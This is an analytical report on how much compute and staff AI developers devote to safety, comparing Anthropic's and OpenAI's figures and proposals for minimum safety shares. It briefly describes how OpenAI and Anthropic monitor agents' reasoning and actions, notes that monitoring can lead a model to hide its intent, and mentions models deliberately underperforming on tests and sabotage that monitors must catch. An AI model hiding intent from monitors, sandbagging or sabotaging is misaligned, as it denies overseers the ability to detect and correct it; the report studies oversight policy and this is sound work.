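A pledge of money to a named recipient is the easiest kind to check, because the recipient knows whether the money arrived. In February 2026, OpenAI announced a $7.5 million grant to The Alignment Project in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, created this fund to pay for research outside the big developers. According to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*, the fund typically gives each project between £50,000 and £1 million, and OpenAI has no say in which projects it picks. The grant is about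 0.015% of the $50 billion OpenAI is expected to spend on compute in 2026.

Pledges in kind are harder to value. The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* reports that OpenAI made the $1 billion commitment on 3 September 2026. OpenAI will provide it to water utilities, electric grid operators, community banks and similar organisations as subsidised access to its own tools, along with training and technical support. OpenAI sets the price of those tools, so it has a lot of influence over how much help $1 billion provides.

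Suppose a developer announces a $100 million commitment of access to its models, measured at list prices, and sells that access at half price. Providing all of it would cost the developer $40 million. If customers take up the whole offer, they pay $50 million and the developer makes $10 million. If they use only half, they benefit half as much, but the announced figure is the same. OpenAI's programme may not work this way. If its chips are fully booked, giving capacity away also loses it sales to other customers, which may be worth much more than the cost of running the models. To value the pledge, an outsider would need to know the discount, the amount used and what the service costs to provide.

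For safety researchers, compute in kind has some advantages over money. Researchers with money may still be unable to buy enough chips in a shortage, and outsiders cannot buy access to an unreleased model. A promise of 10,000 chips also protects researchers from rent increases like those of 2026. At 2024 prices, the $130 million that the Foundation was preparing for all of AI resilience would rent about 6,000 H100s for a year, fewer than the 10,000 in the fixed version of the 20% pledge.

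The Superalignment team had no good way to enforce OpenAI's pledge. Managers could reduce the team's allocation every quarter, and Kahn's sources said that without Sutskever it had nobody with enough influence to argue for more. An outside organisation with a signed grant agreement would be better able to enforce a pledge.

The Foundation may combine the two forms. In its *Open roles*, the OpenAI Foundation advertised for someone to secure model access from OpenAI and look into buying or renting compute for its grantees. If OpenAI donates the access, the value of the donation will depend on OpenAI's prices, as in the cyberdefence programme. If the Foundation pays for the access, part of its charitable spending will return to OpenAI as revenue. Anyone adding up safety spending would then have to avoid counting the same dollar twice, as a grant and as OpenAI's compute.

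## How much of their compute Anthropic and OpenAI say goes to safety

Anthropic estimated that safety took about 6% of its research compute during one week in July 2026. OpenAI said in August that monitoring its most capable models takes compute equal to about 20% of the compute being monitored. Mark Chen, an OpenAI executive, reportedly told MIT Technology Review in September that 5% to 10% of compute had moved from training new models to safety. Each figure is a percentage of something different, so OpenAI's generally higher figures don't show that it devotes more compute to safety than Anthropic.

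### Where the figures come from

The 6% estimate comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, posted on 17 September. The post proposes that developers report how much of their research AI does, how well they oversee their AI agents, and how they divide up their compute. The estimate covers 13 to 20 July, according to Raj's *AI is now building AI*. It counts only compute for AI research and development (R&D), so it excludes the chips that serve customers.

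Anthropic also gave a figure of 12%, and journalists disagree about what it means. Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports it as safety's share of the research that AI carried out, as does Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026). But EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* reports it as AI-driven research's share of all R&D compute, which would make it a measure of automation, not safety. More outlets support Soni's reading, though they all relied on the same post. EconoTimes' reading is also somewhat plausible, since one idea in the post was to limit the share of compute available to AI research agents.

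If Soni is right, AI-driven research can't have used more than half of Anthropic's R&D compute, because 12% of half is already the full 6%. If it used a quarter, safety got 4% of the compute used for the remaining research.

Ghaffary wrote in another report, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, that between 6% and 12% of Anthropic's computing resources went to "safety monitoring". The figure is a share of Anthropic's R&D compute rather than of all its compute, and it refers to safety research, which is a different activity from monitoring.

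OpenAI said its new safety monitoring uses compute equal to "roughly 20 percent of the inference compute being monitored", but didn't say how much of its total compute it monitors. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, the system covers all training and evaluation in which models at the level of GPT-5.6 Sol or above can use tools, plus all inference with Astra, which OpenAI had not yet released. The system reads the step-by-step reasoning that a model produces before it acts, and classifiers, programs trained to recognise particular patterns, check the model's internal state. An automated investigator examines anything suspicious and can alert staff. OpenAI aims to raise the alert within 30 minutes, and the run stops if staff can't clear it in that time.

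Chen's figure deserves the least weight. It is unconfirmed, and the reported wording could mean 5% to 10% of all OpenAI's compute or of the compute it had been using for training. The figure is also an increase over an unstated starting share. If he meant all compute and safety previously had 2%, its share would now be 7% to 12%.

| Figure | What it measures | Percentage of what | Period | Evidence |
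|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, about 6% | level of safety work | R&D compute | 13–20 July 2026 | company estimate, via Raj |
| OpenAI, about 20% | added cost of monitoring | monitored inference compute | from August 2026 | company statement, via The Next Web |
| OpenAI, 5–10% | shift from training to safety | unclear | by September 2026 | reported remark by Chen, unconfirmed |

### Why the percentages can't be ranked

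A single developer could truthfully report all three percentages. Suppose it has 1,000 units of compute and uses 500 of them for R&D, including 300 for training new models. It moves 5% of its training compute, 15 units, to safety research, which brings safety research to 30 units, or 6% of R&D. It also monitors 100 units of inference at an overhead of 20%, which takes another 20 units.

Monitoring has the highest percentage in this example, but safety research uses more compute. Together they use 50 units, or 5% of the developer's total compute. A reader couldn't calculate that 5% from the three percentages alone.

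A higher overhead isn't necessarily better, either. If OpenAI learned to do the same monitoring with half the compute, the overhead would fall to 10% and its models would be no less safe. The total cost of monitoring depends mostly on how much inference the system covers. If the covered inference made up a tenth of the $50 billion that OpenAI expected to spend on compute in 2026, monitoring would cost about $1 billion a year. If it made up half, monitoring would cost $5 billion.

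The overhead also doesn't measure how well the monitoring works. The Next Web notes that OpenAI's earlier research found that this technique misses some misbehaviour and can lead a model to hide its intent.

### Anthropic's 6% as a share of all compute

To convert a share of R&D compute into a share of all compute, call safety's share of R&D compute s and R&D's share of all compute r. Safety compute outside R&D, such as the chips that screen customers' requests, makes up a further share m of all compute. Safety's share of the total is then

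s × r + m

Anthropic's filing shows that training, research and the company's own use of Claude made up at least 66% of its compute bill in the first half of 2026. With s at 6%, r at two thirds and m at zero, safety's share is 4%. Over the half-year that would be about $360 million. The conversion needs four assumptions:

- The July week was typical. It fell just after the half-year that the filing covers, and no other week is available for comparison.
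- The post and the filing mean the same thing by research. The filing's category includes all of Anthropic's own use of Claude, and a lawyer who uses it to read contracts isn't doing AI R&D. Taking such uses out would lower r.
- A dollar buys the same amount of computing for every purpose. If researchers get the newest and most expensive chips, R&D's share of spending won't match its share of computing power.
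- No safety work happens outside R&D. This is almost certainly false, because Anthropic screens customers' requests for misuse.

The last assumption matters most. For example, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), which proposes slowing AI development by changing what companies use their chips for, describes a hypothetical company. It uses 64% of its compute for R&D that improves AI capabilities, 4% for other R&D and another 4% for classifiers that detect misuse. The rest serves customers or sits idle.

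| R&D's share of all compute | Safety's share of the total, research only | With misuse classifiers at 4% of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 7% |
| 66% | 4% | 8% |
| 80% | 4.8% | 8.8% |

So the classifiers could double the result, while any reasonable change in R&D's share would move it by only about a percentage point. Dean and Larsen give an example with made-up numbers, in which 5.9% of R&D doesn't improve capabilities. That is almost exactly Anthropic's figure, but it doesn't confirm it, because they made up the numbers two months after Anthropic published its own and may have copied the proportion.

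The conversion also shows that the 6% is hardly comparable to the 20% OpenAI pledged in 2023, which applied to a fixed block of compute.

### What counts as safety work

Infobae lists alignment, interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) and evaluation tests as examples of the safety work in Anthropic's estimate. When work advanced safety and capability equally, Anthropic counted it as capability, and Soni reports that the company therefore calls its figures conservative.

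Dean and Larsen's rule is stricter. They would count compute as capability work if it improves capabilities at all, even when it also improves safety. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, explain why someone might want such a rule. They want a definition that would slow AI progress if companies had to limit capability work, even if companies relabelled their projects to get around the limit. For that purpose, wrongly counting safety work as capability work does much less harm than the reverse. But a rule designed to catch all capability work will understate how much a company does for safety, so it is a poor way to judge whether safety teams have enough compute.

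**Safety training that improves the product.** How much of this training counts as safety work depends on the rule. Out of 100 units of R&D compute, a developer might use 4 for pure safety research, 2 for work that mostly helps safety but also improves the product, and 5 for work that helps both equally. Anthropic's rule counts the first two, so the safety share is 6%. Dean and Larsen's rule counts only the first, which gives 4%. A rule that counted all three would give 11%.

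Borderline work can use enormous amounts of compute. Mathur reports that Anthropic is improving its pretraining data and reinforcement learning environments (the tasks on which models practise) to make its models better aligned. Preparing the data might take little compute, but a training run that uses it takes a great deal. If the company counted even a tenth of such a run as safety work, the share of its compute that it says goes to safety might double.

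Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems, according to Mathur, and is writing its own replacements for some outside software. Most of this work would barely change the share of compute that goes to safety. Moving a training run into a more secure cluster may take a lot of money and staff time, but the chips still do the same training.

**Monitoring.** Anthropic's main internal platform ran around 30,000 agents at any one time in August, and Raj reports that a monitor checks every action before an agent carries it out. A separate system reviews the agents' records afterwards and flags about 100,000 a week. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* puts the flagged share at one or two per thousand, which implies 50 million to 100 million records a week. Human reviewers see about 50 of them, so software does nearly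 all the checking, which could take substantial compute.

It isn't clear whether the 6% includes compute for monitoring agents. If agents used 12% of R&D compute, as EconoTimes reports, and monitoring them took a fifth as much, as it does at OpenAI, monitoring would use 2.4% of R&D compute. Adding that would raise the 6% to 8.4%. The actual increase is probably smaller, because some of the agents' compute goes to running experiments, and OpenAI's one-fifth figure applies only to inference.

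**Safety research by models.** Soni's reading is that AI-driven research is about twice as focused on safety as Anthropic's research overall. One possible reason is that people still direct the largest training runs, which use huge amounts of compute for capability work and so lower safety's share of the compute used outside AI-driven research. Another is that agents may use more compute than people would to reach the same result. In that case, a developer could raise safety's share of its compute by giving safety projects to agents, without learning anything more about its models.

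### Staff transfers as a second measure

Anthropic cautions that compute is an imperfect measure of its attention to safety, because safety research can take a lot of time without needing as much compute as training a frontier model. For example, a team might spend months examining one small model and use very little compute, but staff numbers can reflect that effort.

Anthropic reportedly moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work in August, though that figure is unconfirmed. The evidence for later transfers is stronger. Mathur reports that by November the company had moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mostly from its reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference teams. At that point it was moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders.

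Counting all these people as new safety staff would be misleading. Reliability work keeps a service running and privacy work protects customers' data, but neither does much to keep a powerful model under control. The November transfers are closer to what most people mean by AI safety, and they also take experienced people away from building the next model.

To judge the size of the change, an outsider needs to know how many people worked on safety before and how many technical staff the company has. Suppose a developer has 2,000 technical staff, 200 of them in safety. Moving 100 more into safety raises its share from 10% to 15%, a large change. If the developer then hires 1,000 people within a year, all for product work, the share falls back to 10% even though nobody has left the safety teams.

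The length of the transfers matters just as much. The teams that lent people to safety will probably want them back in January, when Anthropic's postponed pretraining run is due to start. A hundred people contribute about 17 person-years of work in two months and 100 in a year. Developers should report staff time over a year, as well as the number of people they move.

Safety staff and compute don't always increase together. If 100 researchers leave pretraining to read the records that monitors flag, safety gains a lot of skilled labour but almost no compute. When an existing safety team starts using AI agents, its compute use can grow a lot with almost no change in staff.

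### Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI

None of the reports on Anthropic's post compares its 6% with a figure from Google DeepMind, Meta or SpaceXAI. A company document could still contain such a figure, but Anthropic urged other developers to publish comparable measurements, which suggests that it knew of no regular series to compare with its own.

Outsiders can at least estimate the total compute against which a safety share would be measured. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes estimates of the compute that all five developers use for R&D and inference. The estimates count the chips each developer uses rather than the chips it owns, since some developers mostly rent them. If Google DeepMind announced that safety research used 10,000 chips of a stated type, an outsider could compare that with Epoch AI's estimate of Google DeepMind's R&D compute. The result would be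 rough but more useful than a percentage with no stated total.

Even with figures from all five, a ranking wouldn't be fair. Business Today reports that Anthropic acknowledges there is no standard method, so differences between two companies' figures could come entirely from their definitions.

### Whether one week can serve as a baseline

Anthropic plans to keep publishing these measurements, so the July figure could become the baseline for later claims or promises. Anthropic gives dates, a denominator and at least one rule for difficult cases, which is more detail than OpenAI gives for its figures. But a single week is a weak baseline, because the share of compute that goes to safety can change when a company starts or stops one large training run.

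Suppose safety work takes 6 of every 100 units of R&D compute and a pretraining run takes 30. If the developer postpones the run and uses those 30 units to serve customers, R&D shrinks to 70 units and safety's share rises to 8.6% without any additional safety work. Anthropic's own pretraining delay could raise safety's share in a sample week in late 2026, and the share could fall again when pretraining starts. Anthropic expects its numbers to shift if developers coordinate to slow down, and some of that shift would come from changes in total R&D compute.

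A company that chooses which week to report can also pick one that makes its safety share look high. Anthropic published the July estimate almost two months after the week it covers. There is no evidence that it chose a favourable week, and 6% is not an impressive figure. But once a company has promised to raise its share, it has a reason to pick a favourable week or to schedule its safety experiments for the week it will measure. Reporting averages over a whole quarter would largely remove that problem, as would having an outside evaluator choose the weeks at random.

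Changes in definition, such as starting to count ties as safety work, are harder to catch. Statistical agencies deal with this by calculating figures for at least one period under both the old and new definitions. Anthropic could do the same by recalculating the July week whenever it changes its definitions.

The label "conservative" applies only to the treatment of ties, so Anthropic's 6% could still be too high if it counted tests of a model's general abilities as safety work. To let readers judge such choices, Dean and Larsen propose that companies publish their compute allocation every two weeks, along with descriptions of about 30 projects they classified as non-capability work, chosen at random but with larger projects more likely to be picked. Such a list would have made the July figure far more informative without necessarily revealing much about how Anthropic trains its models.

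Outside checks may come soon. Anthropic wants independent evaluators working inside the company to monitor measurements of this kind, and Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that it has begun working with them. But thezvi argues that developers aren't giving evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, partly because they have intellectual property to protect. Checking the share of compute that goes to safety requires this kind of access, because an evaluator may need to see a job's code and data to tell whether it was really safety research, and these can include a developer's most valuable trade secrets.

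## Proposals for a minimum safety share

Outsiders have proposed safety shares several times larger than the 6% of research compute that Anthropic reported. In 2024 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors argued in the journal *Science* that safety and ethical use should get at least a third of what developers spend on AI research, according to Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026). The 2026 proposals mostly concern compute instead of money.

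The AI Futures Project would require companies to use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research whose code and results they publish, leaving at most 5% for capability research. Companies could instead donate the safety compute to nonprofits. The group is confident that strict limits would be right by the time AI can fully automate software engineering, a milestone it calls Automated Coder. Its members' median forecasts for that milestone fall between 2027 and 2030. The group would start the safety minimum at around 5%, low enough to do little harm if companies used all of it for capabilities, and raise it once the rules seemed to work.

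Dean and Larsen would instead cap capability research, for example at 15% of compute from January 2027. A cap alone doesn't guarantee that any of the freed compute goes to safety, because a company could give it all to customers. In their illustration of a somewhat looser cap, capability research falls from 64% of compute to 19%, but other R&D rises only from 4% to 11%, and customers get most of the rest.

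*We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026), posted on the forum LessWrong on 19 November, proposes that developers commit a quarter of their compute to safety by the time models score 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and more after that. ptd thinks 25% is far too little for models that capable, but that companies might agree to it and set a useful precedent.

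| Proposal | What it counts | Share of what | Trigger | Justification | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least a third | Safety and ethical use | R&D budget | None | Safety gets too little | Public appeal |
| At least 25%, with 70% for customers | Published safety research | All compute | Automated Coder, with a 5–20% pilot sooner | More time for safety while companies keep earning | Publication, and auditors inside the company |
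| At most 15% | Any work that improves capabilities | All compute | January 2027 | About a year's delay, to arrange a lasting policy | Company logs, public reports and an outside auditor |
| 25%, then more | Compute for safety | All compute or research compute, depending on the reading | 205 ECI points | Comparison with nuclear power | Company commitments or government pressure |

### What the accounts can show

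Company accounts show that Anthropic and OpenAI would miss the customer minimum by a wide margin. Serving paying customers and free users accounted for at most 34% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026, about half of what the AI Futures Project would require. At OpenAI, subtracting R&D from Microsoft's charges for 2025 leaves at most 38% for customers. Both companies would also have far exceeded a 15% cap unless most of their R&D had no effect on capabilities. The accounts measure dollars rather than chip-hours, but the gaps are too large for price differences to explain.

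The same accounts have no line for safety, so they can be used to work out a safety minimum in dollars but not to show that a developer meets it. For Anthropic in that half-year, a third of research compute would be about $2 billion, and 6% is about $360 million. A 25% minimum would be $1.5 billion if it applied to research compute, or $2.2 billion if it applied to all compute. Bengio's target would also apply to salaries, and "ethical use" is broad enough that a developer could count a lot of ordinary product work.

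Companies would have to prove compliance with records of individual computing jobs. Dean and Larsen want each company to log who ran every job, on which chips, for how long and with what code or data. The company would convert the hours into a common chip unit, use AI and human reviewers to classify the jobs, and publish the totals for an auditor to check. On their website, they concede that this basic version isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, when companies would have strong reasons to cheat. They think further measures could limit the error to about 6%. If they mean 6% of all compute, a company reporting 15% for capability research might be using 21%.

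They also want the reports to carry legal consequences. Companies would first include the reports in the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires, and later in financial disclosures.

### Safety's share of a nuclear plant

ptd's 25% comes from nuclear power, where, by ptd's account, safety often takes 20% to 30% of a plant's capital cost at the low end. One of the two documents ptd links to is a summary of reactor vendors' answers, so some of the evidence comes from companies describing their own designs.

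Even if the range is right, a plant's capital cost is the wrong denominator, because it is spent once, while a developer would give up a quarter of its compute every year. The nuclear spending also goes on equipment for a known design, such as containment buildings and emergency cooling. The closest equivalent at an AI developer is probably the cost of monitoring models and securing data centres, which is a different kind of expense from research on controlling models that nobody has built yet.

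Regulators told nuclear builders what a plant had to withstand, and safety's share of the cost followed from meeting those requirements rather than being chosen in advance. If AI regulators did the same, safety's share might turn out to be 5% or 60%. The nuclear figure also depends on which costs count as safety. If a $10 billion plant has $1.5 billion of emergency equipment and $1 billion of thick walls that both hold up the building and contain radiation, safety's share is 25% if the walls are included and 15% if they aren't.

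The comparison suggests that an industry can spend that much on safety and still sell its product, though critics of nuclear regulation would say that safety costs are one reason so few plants get built.

### When models would reach 205 points

ptd derives the trigger, a score of 205, by comparing two disasters. ptd puts the damage from Chernobyl at $700 billion and the damage from the worst AI attack so far, a 2026 hack of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, at roughly $3 billion to $6 billion. The strongest public model at the time of the hack, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored 169. ptd assumes that danger doubles with every 5 points, because 5 points used to correspond to a doubling in the length of task that models could complete in METR's tests. Going from $4.5 billion, the middle of the range for the hack, to $700 billion takes 7.3 doublings, or 36 points above 169.

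ptd calls the assumption heavily simplified, and the threshold depends on it almost entirely. If danger doubled every 3 points, the same calculation would give 191. If it doubled every 10, it would give 242.

Gaining 36 points would take just over two and a half years at the recent pace of 14 points a year, or two and a quarter years at a slightly faster 16. The dates below are counted from Astra's release in September 2026.

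| Pace | Years to gain 36 points | Models reach 205 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points a year | 3.6 | April 2030 |
| 14 points a year | 2.6 | March 2029 |
| 16 points a year | 2.25 | December 2028 |
| 20 points a year | 1.8 | June 2028 |
| 14 points in the first year, then 28 a year | 1.8 | June 2028 |
| 28 points a year | 1.3 | December 2027 |

The trigger date can also move without any change in the models. Epoch AI listed Astra at 167 in September, two points below ptd's figure, probably because more test results came in afterwards. Two points equal about seven weeks of progress. The scale itself could cause a larger revision, because it has no fixed point above GPT-5's 150. If new data widened every gap above GPT-5 by a tenth, Astra would score 171, the measured pace would also rise by a tenth, and the trigger would arrive about four months earlier.

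A workable commitment would therefore have to specify the edition of the index, who runs the tests, and whether unreleased models count. If a developer kept its best model in-house for six months, that model would be 7 or 8 points ahead of the public one, so it would be at about 212 when the public model reached 205. The AI Futures Project's forecasting model puts AI that outperforms top human experts at nearly all cognitive work at 210. Even if the developer released every model immediately, going from 205 to 210 would take only about four months.

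Developers could also make a model underperform on purpose to avoid the trigger. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect this by training the model further on the test tasks and checking the company's research for signs of the deception.

A gradual increase would be better than a single trigger, and outsiders could check it sooner. If a developer's safety share had to rise in a straight line from 6% at 169 points to 25% at 205, the share would have to reach about 13% at 183 points, probably by September 2027.

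### Taking compute from customers or from research

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, has built a model of who should give up the compute for additional safety research. It covers one developer during a "takeoff period" that runs from Automated Coder to AI that beats top experts. At full speed, the period lasts 18 months, with the developer using 50% of its compute for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% for serving customers. Total compute doubles every six months.

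The danger is a permanent loss of human control over AI. If it hasn't happened yet, its probability per month is roughly

λ = (h + k × pace) × e^(−S)

Here h is the monthly risk of having a model at a given capability, k is the risk of each step up in capability, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. Adding about 0.7 to S halves all later danger. Knowledge grows in proportion to

½ + ½ √(s / 5%)

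where s is safety's share of compute. Half of the learning at the starting share needs no dedicated compute, and the other half has diminishing returns. Raising the share from 5% to 25% therefore makes knowledge grow only 62% faster.

A regulator tries to minimise the probability of catastrophe under two limits. Customers may lose no more than a fixed amount of the service they would otherwise have received during the takeoff period (11.5% in the main case), and no capability may arrive more than 12 months late.

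Taking compute from customers immediately reduces their service but delays nothing. Taking it from capability research gives safety researchers more time before each advance, but it also prolongs the danger at each level of capability and makes customers wait longer for better models. They also wait longer for the end of the takeoff period, when capability research stops and its chips become available for other uses. How much that last delay matters depends on whether customers could use the chips.

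These are Gan's results for each percentage point of compute moved to safety, starting from a split of 50% for research, 14.8% for safety and 35.2% for customers. Danger is the sum of the monthly probabilities over the takeoff period, and service is measured as an index, not in money.

| | From customers | From research, if customers could use all the freed chips | From research, if customers could use none of them |
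|---|---|---|---|
| Danger removed | 0.033 | 0.041 | 0.041 |
| Service lost | 0.39 | 0.66 | 0.37 |
| Danger removed per unit of service lost | 0.084 | 0.062 | 0.111 |

Cutting research removes 25% more danger in this example, but it's the better choice only if customers couldn't use many of the freed chips. The regulator should take the compute for safety from customers if they could use more than 63.5% of all compute after the takeoff period. Otherwise, some of it should come from research.

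### Which results depend on the assumptions

The 63.5% figure is very sensitive to the calibration. If research starts with 65% of compute instead of 50%, the break-even point rises to 97%, and the safety compute should come from research however many chips customers could use. Gan also assumes that the value of service grows with the square root of its amount, and describes this as a choice about how to value service, not an estimate. If extra service loses value faster (a fourth root), the break-even point exceeds 100%. If it loses value more slowly (a power of three quarters), the point falls to 43%, and the safety compute should come from serving customers in both cases.

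Whether the compute for safety should come from customers or research also depends on the limit on lost service. Each further cut hurts customers more as their remaining compute shrinks, so once the limit lets them lose more than about 30% of their service, taking compute from research does less harm. A 25% safety share taken entirely from customers would reduce their service by about a quarter, more than twice the main limit. The length of the takeoff period barely affects which source is better.

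Gan took the catastrophe probabilities from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, so they aren't independent evidence of how dangerous AI is. In that example, the probability is 75% at full speed, 58% with a constant 14.8% safety share, and 51% if the developer concentrates the same sacrifice by customers early in the takeoff period. If the full-speed probability is 25% instead, concentrating the sacrifice early reduces it to 14%.

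Applying the model to Anthropic, Gan concludes that research should pay. At least 73% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers, and the conclusion would reverse if research's share were below 64%. But excluding free users lowers the 73% to 66%, and also excluding the 6% of research compute that went to safety lowers it to 62%. These figures are still minimums, but they include staff using Claude for ordinary office work, so Anthropic could be on either side of the 64% threshold.

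The equations also allow a rough test of the AI Futures Project's minimums. If capability research gets a constant share x, the takeoff period ends in month t, where

2^(t/12) = 1 + 1.83 / √(x / 50%)

With x at 5%, it ends in month 33, which is 15 months late and misses Gan's deadline. But the AI Futures Project assumes that safety research would advance capabilities as much as another 5% of compute would. That raises x to 10% and cuts the delay to about 10 months, which is within the limit. The plan's effect on timing therefore depends heavily on how much safety work improves capabilities, which is the hardest thing for an auditor to measure.

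### Committing before anyone knows what works

Developers and regulators would have to choose a safety share without knowing how productive safety research will be. Gan tests this with 13 versions of the model. In the ten where safety work doesn't advance capabilities, fixed shares chosen in advance give a catastrophe probability within 0.28 percentage points of what a fully informed regulator could achieve by choosing from the same menu.

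Part of this result follows from the model's structure. If safety work doesn't affect capabilities, customers lose the same amount under a given set of shares whether or not the research succeeds, so the regulator knows in advance which shares keep that loss acceptable. The ranking of those shares hardly changes in the simulations, but it could change more under other assumptions.

When safety work does advance capabilities, the regulator can do up to 5.9 points worse than an informed one in the main case, where customers can use all the freed chips. Committing early can also make the outcome only slightly worse while the danger remains very high. In one version, where danger continues after the takeoff period, the probability of catastrophe is 99% under the chosen shares.

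Gan's findings on timing count against a late trigger like ptd's. The best plan with a single change of shares puts 26% of compute into safety near the start of the takeoff period and then returns to 5%, because early knowledge protects against everything that follows. The AI Futures Project expects time late in the takeoff period to be worth more, since smarter AI systems could help with safety research. Gan and the AI Futures Project disagree mainly about whether lessons from weaker models carry over to stronger ones, as Gan's main case assumes, and about how much more productive safety research will become. That productivity would have to rise more than 3.2-fold during the takeoff period to reverse Gan's result.

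### Objections and replies

A developer that has to reach 25% could rename capability projects as safety research. Westover and Sheffield point out that a regulator could prevent this by counting everything a developer does as capability work, but they want a narrower rule so that companies can use the remaining compute for safety. The AI Futures Project would require companies to publish their safety research, so a company that did capability research with its safety compute would pay the whole cost and share the results with its competitors. This is a good safeguard for large projects, but companies would keep their best code out of experiments they had to publish, which could make the safety research less relevant to their actual models. The AI Futures Project would therefore let auditors approve exceptions.

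Critics can also argue that much of the compute would be wasted. If a developer's total compute tripled every year until models reached 205 points, raising its safety share from 6% to 25% would mean using about 50 to 70 times as much compute for safety as it does now. There may not be enough good experiments, or enough people to run them. Starting at 5% and letting developers donate compute to outside researchers both reduce this risk. Monitoring could also use a lot of compute without requiring many new research ideas.

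Requiring the same percentage from every developer can hurt small developers more than large ones. Suppose one developer has 1,000 units of compute and another has 50. After each gives up a quarter, they have 750 and 37.5 left. If a competitive training run takes 40 units, only the small developer has to abandon it. Logging and audits would also cost the small developer more relative to its size, and a new company without customers couldn't meet a 70% customer minimum. A capability trigger would spare developers whose models are far from the frontier, and Dean and Larsen discuss limiting their rules to frontier companies.

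Another problem with voluntary minimums is that they slow only the developers that adopt them. Fist, Khan and colleagues argue in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that policy should avoid systematically disadvantaging more cautious developers. A legal minimum would avoid this within one country, though the United States might need a new law to set one.

The most serious objection is that a share of compute measures effort, not safety. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives an example of how much the two can differ. Modelling by the AI Futures Project, where Lifland works, suggests that Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because other research continues. By contrast, waiting 14 days before using each new model for AI research would postpone the full automation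 of that research by about two weeks, if Anthropic did so throughout the takeoff period.

Regulators could instead limit risk directly. In the long term, the AI Futures Project would prefer a system in which outside assessors estimate each company's risk and hold it below a ceiling, such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month. But nobody knows how to measure this risk well, companies would press the assessors for low estimates, and a hostile government could use their judgements against a company it disliked. Compute is much easier to measure. Lifland favours limits on research compute over Amodei's approach of blocking models that reach certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety.

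The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, proposes setting thresholds for when automated AI research poses severe risks, and giving companies incentives to shift resources to other work once they cross one. ptd's proposal also uses a measured capability to trigger a change in inputs, but neither approach shows whether the additional safety work succeeds. Developers could report a result alongside the safety share, such as how often their monitors catch sabotage that testers have planted. If a developer's safety share doubled and its monitors caught no more of the sabotage, outsiders would have good reason to question how it used the extra compute.
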